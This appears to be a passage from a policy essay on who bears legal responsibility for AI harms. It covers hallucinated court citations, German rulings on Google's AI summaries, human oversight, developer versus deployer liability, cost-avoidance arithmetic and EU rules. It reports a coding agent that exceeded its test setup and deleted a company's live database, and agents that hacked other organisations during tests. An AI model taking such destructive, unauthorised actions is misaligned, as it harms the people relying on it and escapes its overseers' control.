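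The database held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*. By late December it held about 712, roughly 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545 on 4 June 2026. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

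| Period | Cases added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to late December 2025 | 583 | about 80 |
| Late December 2025 to 4 June 2026 | 833 | about 160 |
| 4 June to 10 October 2026 | 639 | about 150 |

Sanctions have not ended the problem. The pace roughly doubled and then levelled off while courts were penalising lawyers more often than ever. The sanctions may still have had some effect. Many more people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so the total could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful. The database also includes people who represented themselves, who have no licence to lose. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented material, so the counts cannot show how well sanctions deter.

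A personal duty seems to need help from design. Charlotin has built an automated checker that looks for invented references. If courts ran every filing through such a checker, they could catch many false citations, whether the person filing was careless, ignorant or dishonest. UNC Law Library describes a smaller step taken by one US state, which requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist, so a lawyer who skips the check also has to make a false statement.

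### Users who could have checked

A lawyer who signs a brief has accepted a duty to check it, but someone who types a question into a search engine has not accepted a duty to check the answer, and a false answer may harm a stranger.

That happened to two Munich publishers in January 2026. When someone searched for their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's auto-complete suggested, an AI-written summary above the results described the business as known for dubious practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. The publishers complained in February, by letter and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information but did not compare the summary with its sources. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims.

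Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court was willing to assume this, but held that the possibility of refuting a statement "does not generally relieve one of liability for that statement". It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The summary made sense by itself and contained nothing to suggest it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. A summary that everyone had to verify link by link would also be much less useful.

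The court then considered who could prevent the harm. Only Google controlled the algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the pages it drew on. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, because the owners had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no adequate remedy against anyone.

Evidence also suggests that users who followed the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the summaries' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers.

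Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. A court in Aachen has since followed the same reasoning. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google rejected the doctor's complaint and then did not act on his lawyer's warning. On 24 September the court banned the statements and remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had asked its own AI about the doctor's objections.

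German courts do not all agree. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. It held that Google only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. The trademark claim depended on whether Google had used a sign in its own commercial communication, so the Berlin court was deciding a different legal question from the Munich court. Even so, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin court's approach, arguing that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could make providers suppress too much. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon address the wider issue, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case under unfair-competition law (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

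The Munich ruling limits the duty of users without contradicting the American decisions. A lawyer's duty to check a citation protects the court and the client who rely on her, but it does not excuse the company that supplied the citation, just as a searcher's ability to check does not excuse Google. The Munich court did not look for an engineer to blame, since this form of liability requires no fault. But if Google disobeys the ruling, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach or detain members of its management, so individuals can still be penalised for a company's breach.

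### Harm as somebody else's part of the chain

Many people who build AI systems do not see preventing harm as their duty, as Widder and Nafus found in interviews with engineers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) links this finding to modularity, the practice of building a system from separately made parts. Engineers take responsibility for the parts they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

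This attitude is older than today's language models. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of developers in industry, found that developers passed the main responsibility to users, no matter how responsibly the developers themselves behaved. The same developers thought users lacked the technical skill to benefit from details of how the system worked, so they were relying on users to manage risks they did not expect them to understand.

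Other engineers see a problem but can do little about it. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved.

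Specialist staff have similar difficulties. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their concerns were hard to express in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they depended on. Workers therefore took a great personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

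These interviews predate most of today's AI agents, and their samples are too small to show how common the attitude is. More recent work gives little reason to think the difficulty has passed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each organisation plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 experts, including engineers and AI regulation researchers, to propose a framework of "constitutive" unaccountability.

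Both sides can use this evidence. Supporters of individual responsibility can argue that engineers have learned to disown their duties, and that naming the responsible person would stop them. Supporters of the design view can reply that the ethics staff accepted their duties and still made no progress. The second point seems harder to answer because it concerns people who were already trying to fulfil their duties.

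### Overseers who cannot oversee

Organisations often respond to the risks of automated decisions by assigning someone to review them. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies assume that a reviewer will recognise a bad recommendation and override it. Green argues that, according to the evidence, people often defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and frequently make the decision worse when they overrule it.

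Green thinks an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none. The reviewer reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that might otherwise have met more resistance. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review.

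The usual reply is that reviewers fail because of the conditions they work in. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an effective overseer needs:

- enough power to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- access to the relevant facts;
- self-control, which fatigue, for example, can undermine;
- intentions that fit the role.

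An organisation can provide much of this. The bank would need 80 clerks to read a whole day's conversations if each clerk read 50. But if only 200 of the conversations mention a charge, four clerks could read all 200 and check the charges against the current list. The bank could let any of these clerks suspend the assistant.

This reply works best when the overseer can check the output against an independent source, such as a price list or a law report, before anyone acts on it. It works much less well when someone has to watch for hours for a rare failure and respond in seconds, as Uber's operator had to. The evidence Green wants in advance would help an organisation tell which kind of job it has created. He and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to, since neither would accept a reviewer who had not been shown to be capable of the task.

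### What a personal duty requires

A personal duty can prevent harm only if the person knows enough to recognise the problem, has time to look for it, has the authority to act, and can speak up without being punished. This applies to everyone in the development chain.

| Person | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer signing a brief | Can look up every case | Usually enough, unless the brief arrives late | Can refuse to sign | An employer may not order her to mislead a court |
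| Bank clerk | Knows the current charges | Enough for one conversation in eighty | Cannot suspend the assistant | Depends largely on her manager |
| Engineer at the software firm | Knows the sample conversations, but not the leaflet | Depends on the release date | Can propose a change to the product | Depends largely on the firm |

Trying harder will not by itself give people the knowledge they lack. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that a regulator holds responsible for the AI it uses may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only once the system is in use. The paper would still leave the firm with primary responsibility, but would have regulators take more account of what suppliers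 contributed. A clerk at the firm usually knows less than the firm does, so her personal duty should be even narrower.

Protection from retaliation is patchy. In 2025 California passed a law that forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers far more workplaces, and protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting, among other things, a breach of a legal obligation. The clerk might qualify if she reported that the bank was misinforming customers about charges. The engineer would find it harder to qualify if she reported only that the sample conversations had made the model too sure of itself, because that may not break any law.

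## Whether the model developer or the deployer should carry more

An engineer who thinks her firm's sample conversations made the bank's assistant give overconfident answers can do little more than complain, because fixing the problem takes a company's money. Three companies could pay for a fix. Her firm could rewrite the conversations, the model developer could retrain the model, or the bank could send mortgage questions back to its staff. Each would prefer one of the others to pay. The public argument about AI liability is mostly about two of the three, the model developer and the deployer, which here is the bank.

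### What developers know and what deployers choose

People who would place more responsibility on the developer argue first that developers know their models' limitations and the ways they tend to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable. The bank can discover that its assistant gave a wrong answer, but it cannot find out why the model tends to give definite answers or change that tendency. The developer can change it for every customer with one repair.

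This case is stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments. The same paper separates *goal autonomy*, which only the user has, from *solution autonomy*, the agent's freedom to choose the means. When someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight, the agent chooses all the steps, and the developer's training did much to shape those choices.

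A further argument is that the developer profits most, so it should bear the losses too. If it pays for the harm its model does, the model's price will include that cost, and customers will buy less of a dangerous one. But the developer does not always profit most. A bank that replaces a call centre with a model may save far more than it pays the developer.

The case for placing more responsibility on deployers and users is that they choose the purpose, know the setting and give the instructions. New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, notes that nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give those answers. But the city had decided to offer legal guidance to people who would act on it, and could have asked its lawyers to check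 a sample of the answers. A developer selling one model for thousands of purposes could hardly test it against New York's rules on tips.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a related argument in 2024, when the agency penalised Rytr for offering an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. He warned in a dissent that punishing a developer because other people could misuse a multipurpose tool would discourage innovation (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The FTC cancelled the Rytr order the following year, under his leadership.

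A developer can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the question that triggers it, so the unpredictability of uses protects developers less than it first appears to. The bank was responsible for finding the leaflet, but the developer was responsible for finding the model's tendency to ignore the conflict.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of a harm on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at least cost, even if another party behaved worse. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

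Suppose a developer can repair a fault in its model for $5 million, or each affected deployer can protect its own product for $10,000. The two options cost the same if the fault affects 500 deployers. If it affects 2,000, protecting every product would cost $20 million, so the developer should act. If it affects 50, protecting them all would cost $500,000, so the deployers should act.

This version assumes that the developer's repair and a deployer's repair would each remove all the harm, and that every deployer faces the same risk. In a more realistic example, the developer's repair prevents only three-quarters of the harm, and the risk varies among the 2,000 deployers. Of these, 1,900 use the model for low-stakes work and can each expect $8,000 of harm, while 100 are banks that can each expect $80,000. A deployer's repair still costs $10,000 and removes whatever harm is left in its product.

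| Who acts | Cost of repairs | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $23.2 million | $23.2 million |
| All 2,000 deployers | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| The 100 banks | $1 million | $15.2 million | $16.2 million |
| The developer | $5 million | $5.8 million | $10.8 million |
| The developer and the 100 banks | $6 million | $3.8 million | $9.8 million |

The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to repair the model and for the banks, which have more at stake, to add a check of their own. The other 1,900 deployers should rely on the repair alone, because a check would cost each of them $10,000 and prevent $2,000 of harm.

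Courts rarely have figures like these. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier question: which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer? The developer is usually better placed when the fault is inside the model, because only the developer can estimate the cost of retraining. When the harm depends on the setting, it is usually the deployer, who knows how much a wrong answer would harm its customers.

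Sometimes more than two parties could take responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, went beyond its test setup and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had built the agent, PocketOS had deployed it, and a cloud company hosted the data. Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask in such situations, but training is expensive and its results are uncertain. Cursor could require a person to approve every deletion. PocketOS could keep powerful credentials out of the agent's reach. The cloud company could hold deleted data for a few days before erasing it, which would also protect customers from their own employees' mistakes. On cost alone, the cloud company may be the best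 placed to act, although it built no part of the AI.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

*Negligence* makes a party pay for harm it caused by taking less care than it owed. *Strict liability* makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Product liability* makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for harm the defect caused, often without proof of carelessness.

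Negligence and strict liability differ in who compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a negligence case, the court does. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, the party makes the comparison, since it will pay for the harm in any case. This works well for AI developers, whose costs and options a court would struggle to reconstruct. It works badly if the law holds the wrong party liable, such as a deployer that has to pay for every wrong answer but cannot retrain the model.

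### Europe's revised product rules

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law. Germany's new law takes effect that day and expressly covers software and AI. Hesse (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that manufacturers may then have to pay for harm from faulty software or missing security updates, provided a defect in the product caused it.

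The directive places most of the burden on the companies that supply the deployer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if it is not at fault. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this may include the developer of the underlying model. If both are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from either, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves. A company that merely uses the product in its work is generally not liable under the directive, though other laws may apply to it.

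The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

But the directive only lets people claim for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, not for lost money alone. A couple in France who lost the equivalent of £3,800 because of a wrong answer would have no claim under it. A French company in PocketOS's position would have no claim either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

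The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers without creating a general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his colleagues disagree about trying again. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair, but the existing product liability directive already covers a charger that burns someone. The harder cases are AI systems that cost people money or treat them unfairly without injuring anyone.

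### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Some of the administration's opponents also support enforcing existing law, including Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

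This approach does not require legislators to predict what will go wrong, but existing law may not cover the incidents that started the debate, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires someone to have gained access intentionally. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents. According to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and "no one could be liable under current law". A victim could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent, but would have to show what reasonable care in testing an agent looks like. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found that existing law may provide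 no clear answer, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the gaps are most serious for model developers.

The Act does apply to some agents. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts, even though the users had asked it to. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not also given permission. Perplexity, which has appealed, had built the agent to log in, so the court did not have to consider an action that nobody intended.

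At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson objected to language that makes agents sound like people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests end in hacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies his remarks to any business that uses agents.

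This is consistent with his position on Rytr if whoever gives the instruction is liable, although some commentators took it as a reversal. Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have asked for the fake reviews. In the cybersecurity tests, the developers gave the instructions, so they were also the users. On that reading, Ferguson's principle would put more responsibility on deployers and users in everyday business, which is close to the opposite of Bessent's. It is also unclear who would be liable under this principle when a tool does something nobody told it to do, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the database.

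Two proposals in Congress focus on developers' liability. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably limited its models' ability to hack, which is a form of negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability. The Hawley–Murphy bill would leave courts to decide what counts as a reasonable limit while standards are changing every few months. Courts would not have to make that decision under Trahan's draft, but a developer could have to pay for harm caused by a deployer's carelessness unless the law also let it recover a share.

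California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that built, altered or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by blaming the system, but it does not decide which of them should pay. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, a court let claims proceed on the theory that the company's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Under that theory, a company in the middle of the supply chain could be directly liable to job applicants who never dealt with it.

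### Firms that modify a model

The software firm in the bank example sits between the model developer and the deployer, because it bought a model and changed it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls such a firm a *downstream developer*, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built. The term also covers firms that leave the model unchanged and write programs around it, for example to turn it into an agent.

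There are a great many deployers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Modifying a model is also cheap, since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques tested raised a model's scores more than using five times the training computation would have.

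Such firms are a hard case because their modifications can unintentionally undo the developer's work. Researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The firm and the developer may both miss this, since each knows only its own part of the work. The cheapest-cost-avoider test cannot settle such a case in advance because the answer depends on the modification.

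Williams and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | What it might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate firms that modify models | Register, test the modified model, report incidents | Thousands of firms, many of them small and without full access to the model |
| Make the original developer manage the risk | Test likely modifications, vet customers, watch for dangerous fine-tuning | Nobody can predict every modification, and developers may ban useful ones |
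| Add no new rules | Clarify how negligence law applies, publish voluntary guidance | Victims struggle to prove fault, and firms can ignore guidance |

Regulating only the original developer also leaves a loophole. If the law forbade a company to train its model on certain data, the company could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and adding duties for original developers when governments regulate them. They would extend duties to firms that modify models only if harm from modified models continues. Those duties would cover only firms that had modified a regulated model and had either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe that their modification created an unacceptable risk. These firms would have to register, then show either that the risk was not unacceptable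 or that they had dealt with it.

This would exempt the bank's software firm, which did not knowingly alter any safeguard and whose product risks wrong answers about charges rather than a catastrophe. That seems sensible for a licensing-style regime, but it leaves losses like the couple's to ordinary liability law. The proposal also depends heavily on what firms know. A firm that accidentally weakened a model's safety training would be exempt unless something, such as a warning from the original developer, had alerted it. Developers would therefore need a duty to say which modifications are dangerous, and Williams and colleagues include information-sharing among their options.

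Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, regardless of what they knew. It is hard to decide whether training a model on a few thousand sample conversations is a substantial modification.

For models that anyone can download, responsibility shifts further towards the firms that modify them. The developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold, so its easiest precautions all come before release. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose work Farrar describes, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. They class a low-risk open model that thousands of developers have altered as a fox, which society mostly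 tolerates. Its creator would be liable only for releasing a malicious model on purpose or for extreme carelessness.

### Whether liability makes the right party act

Bessent's argument assumes that a company facing lawsuits will prevent the harm. It will do so only if it expects to pay for most of the harm it could have prevented, and it might not expect to, for several reasons.

A small deployer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a start-up with $50,000 in assets might have a 1-in-10 chance of causing $1 million of harm, which it could prevent for $10,000. The expected harm is $100,000, so the precaution is well worth taking. But the start-up can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $5,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careful firms less. The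 law could also make the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot, which would give the developer a reason to vet its customers, but the developer might then refuse to sell to start-ups at all.

Victims may also be unable to trace the harm. In the example with 2,000 deployers, the developer's $5 million repair would prevent $17.4 million of harm. Even if the developer were liable for all of that harm, the repair would save it money only if victims could prove their claims for at least about 29% of it. Many victims would fail to prove theirs, because they know little about how the model works or who altered it. Weinstock expects agents to make this worse, as one agent can divide a task among thousands of others, so no human can easily reconstruct who did what.

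Better records would raise the share of successful claims. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. A legal presumption of responsibility would help victims who lack evidence, but it would sometimes hold a company liable when it had done nothing wrong.

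Contracts can also shift liability. In an *indemnity clause*, one company promises to cover another's legal losses. Williams and colleagues note that such a clause can favour either the developer or the firm that builds on its model. If the developer's standard terms passed all its liability to the 2,000 deployers, the 100 banks would protect themselves and the other 1,900 would do nothing. The total cost would be $16.2 million, compared with a possible $9.8 million.

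The deployers could in theory pay the developer to make the repair. A contribution of $2,500 from each would cover it and save even the low-stakes ones $6,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, as long as bargaining costs little, bargains of this kind will move the work to whoever can do it most cheaply, regardless of who is legally responsible. Here bargaining would cost a lot, because the deployers may not know about the fault and each would gain by letting the others pay. A large bank negotiating directly with a developer could probably reach a sensible bargain, but a small firm that accepts standard terms does not bargain at all.

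Customers at the end of the chain have even less say. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. The EU directive would not shift these losses back, because they are purely financial. People outside the contract are better protected. CPI's summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that deals between vendors and businesses do not bind consumers or regulators. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers to use contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person.

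The couple never agreed to the software firm's terms, so those terms could not take away any claim the couple has against the firm. But they could require the bank to reimburse the firm for whatever it paid the couple. The bank would then bear the cost of a fault in the fine-tuning that it could not see or fix, and the firm would have little financial reason to rewrite its sample conversations.

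## Dividing duties by control and knowledge, in laws and standards

An indemnity clause can make the bank pay for sample conversations it never saw. Many laws and standards start instead from the principle that each party should do what it has the information and power to do. This is fairer to the bank, and it is also practical, because a duty does not prevent harm if the party that holds it cannot perform it.

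### The Berkeley rule

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is a set of voluntary practices, mainly for companies that develop the largest models. Under the profile, an organisation should take on a task in assessing or managing risk if it has the information or ability to do something useful, or the "opportunity to develop capability" for it. It should also take on the task if its access to these things is "substantially greater than others in the value chain", even if it cannot do the task well. A reasonable belief that it might have such access is enough for the organisation to take on the task.

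The word "opportunity" matters because a rule that tied duties to knowledge alone would reward companies for not finding out. Suppose the software firm has never measured how often its assistant gives a definite answer when two documents conflict. It could measure this in a week, so the task still belongs to the firm. The comparison with others covers tasks that nobody can do well. No one can list every way a new model might fail, but its developer can list far more of them than a bank can.

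Barrett and colleagues say, for example, that model developers should run the tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, identify and guard against foreseeable misuse, and tell the companies that build on the model what they need to know. Those companies should study the risks of their own setting, ask the developer for any further information they need, and report serious flaws and near misses to the developer. A firm that substantially changes a model by fine-tuning it should consider taking on the developer's tasks too.

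Unlike Calabresi's test of the cheapest cost avoider, this rule does not consider cost and can give several parties the same task. Under it, both the model developer and the software firm should test how the model handles conflicting documents, because both could do so. Two sets of tests may find more faults than one, but each company may assume that the other has done the testing, like the six employees who share the job of removing old leaflets.

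Within a single company, Barrett and colleagues suggest a remedy called *three lines of defence*. The research team manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk team checks the researchers, and internal auditors check both. The researchers report to the chief executive, while the other two teams report to the board. Separate companies have no shared board, so they would have to agree in a contract who runs each test.

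### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

Companies that rent out computing power faced a similar problem earlier. Amazon Web Services, the largest of them, tells customers that it is responsible for "security of the cloud" and they are responsible for "security in the cloud". Amazon guards the buildings, maintains the machines and keeps each customer's data separate. The customer decides who may log in and how to configure its firewall. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare machine has to update the operating system, while one that rents a finished email service does not.

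This model has several strengths. Customers know how duties are divided before anything goes wrong, and each side's duties cover things it can change. Outside auditors also inspect Amazon's part, and customers can read the auditors' reports instead of relying on Amazon's word.

A clear division still doesn't guarantee that the customer will do its part. In 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall at the American bank Capital One and copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States. The firewall was Capital One's responsibility, and in 2020 a regulator fined the bank $80 million. Amazon, its cloud supplier, released an extra protection against such attacks in November 2019, a few months after the breach, which suggests that the supplier could do more about its customers' mistakes than the division implied. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt,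 2026) describes a wider pattern in which software suppliers in the United States have sometimes passed the management of risks on to users who could not control them.

This way of dividing duties fits AI less well because the parts are harder to separate. A rented machine does the same arithmetic whatever documents the bank stores on it, so an engineer can usually tell whose part failed. The assistant's answer about the mortgage charge depended on the model, the sample conversations and the leaflet together. Amazon can also make a specific promise, such as keeping customers' data apart, and test whether it has kept it, whereas no model developer can promise that its model will always detect a conflict between two documents.

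Microsoft has nonetheless extended the idea to AI by dividing the work into layers for the AI platform, the application and its use. This division helps with tasks within one layer, such as controlling who can log in. It would not help much in the case of the couple's £3,800, which had a cause in every layer.

### What each role must do under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to writing the Berkeley idea into law. It took effect in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. It divides these duties mainly among the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. An ordinary user, such as the bank's customer, has no duties under it.

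Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model and how it was tested, and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers have further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. They must red-team the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep track of serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

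For system providers and deployers, most duties depend on whether a system is *high-risk*. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks throughout the system's life, test it, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The provider must also design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system, and correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the rules. In most cases the provider judges for itself whether the system complies, and no regulator approves it before it is sold.

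Deployers of high-risk systems have less to do. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and monitor the system's behaviour. If they see a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend the system and tell the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties surprisingly light, since deployers are closest to what the system does in practice.

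### When a change makes a company the provider

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the bank were in Dublin and began using its assistant to decide who is creditworthy enough for a mortgage, it would take on the provider's duties, because judging creditworthiness is one of the listed uses. Under amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, the software firm would then have to supply technical documentation, tell the bank about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. The firm would not have to provide this help if it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the assistant for high-risk uses.

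This exception looks wrong if duties should depend on control and knowledge. A firm that warns customers against a use still knows just as much about its assistant, but one sentence in a contract could give the bank a provider's duties when it knows only what a customer knows. The exception does have some justification, since the firm has not agreed to support the use it warned against, and the bank could buy a different product.

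A different test applies to firms that modify a model. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission proposed as a rule of thumb that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The bank's software firm uses far less than that. If it fine-tuned the model on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and went through them three times, it would have processed 15 million tokens. If the developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning would have used about a millionth of the original computing power.

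The threshold exempts thousands of small firms from rules meant for very large companies, but it is based on the effort that goes into changing a model rather than the effect of the change. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, so a firm could undo much of the developer's safety work while staying far below the threshold.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

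The Act states developers' duties briefly, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

The chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. A developer works through roughly these steps:

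1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Test the model, including as part of an agent that uses tools and works towards a goal over many steps. Independent outside evaluators have a part in this.
3. Estimate the possible harm and decide whether it is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for improvements in what the model can do.
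4. If the risk is unacceptable, restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again.
5. Go on monitoring after release, and investigate serious incidents.

The developer also has to send its general safety plan and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale.

The steps are demanding, but developers carry them out using the measures they consider appropriate and justify their choices. The Code lists protections for agents, such as ways to identify them, but makes none of them compulsory. This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, but makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a developer has done too little. The Code does not require developers to assess the risk of wrong answers about bank charges, so a developer could follow it and never test how its model handles an old leaflet.

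### Which duties apply in December 2026

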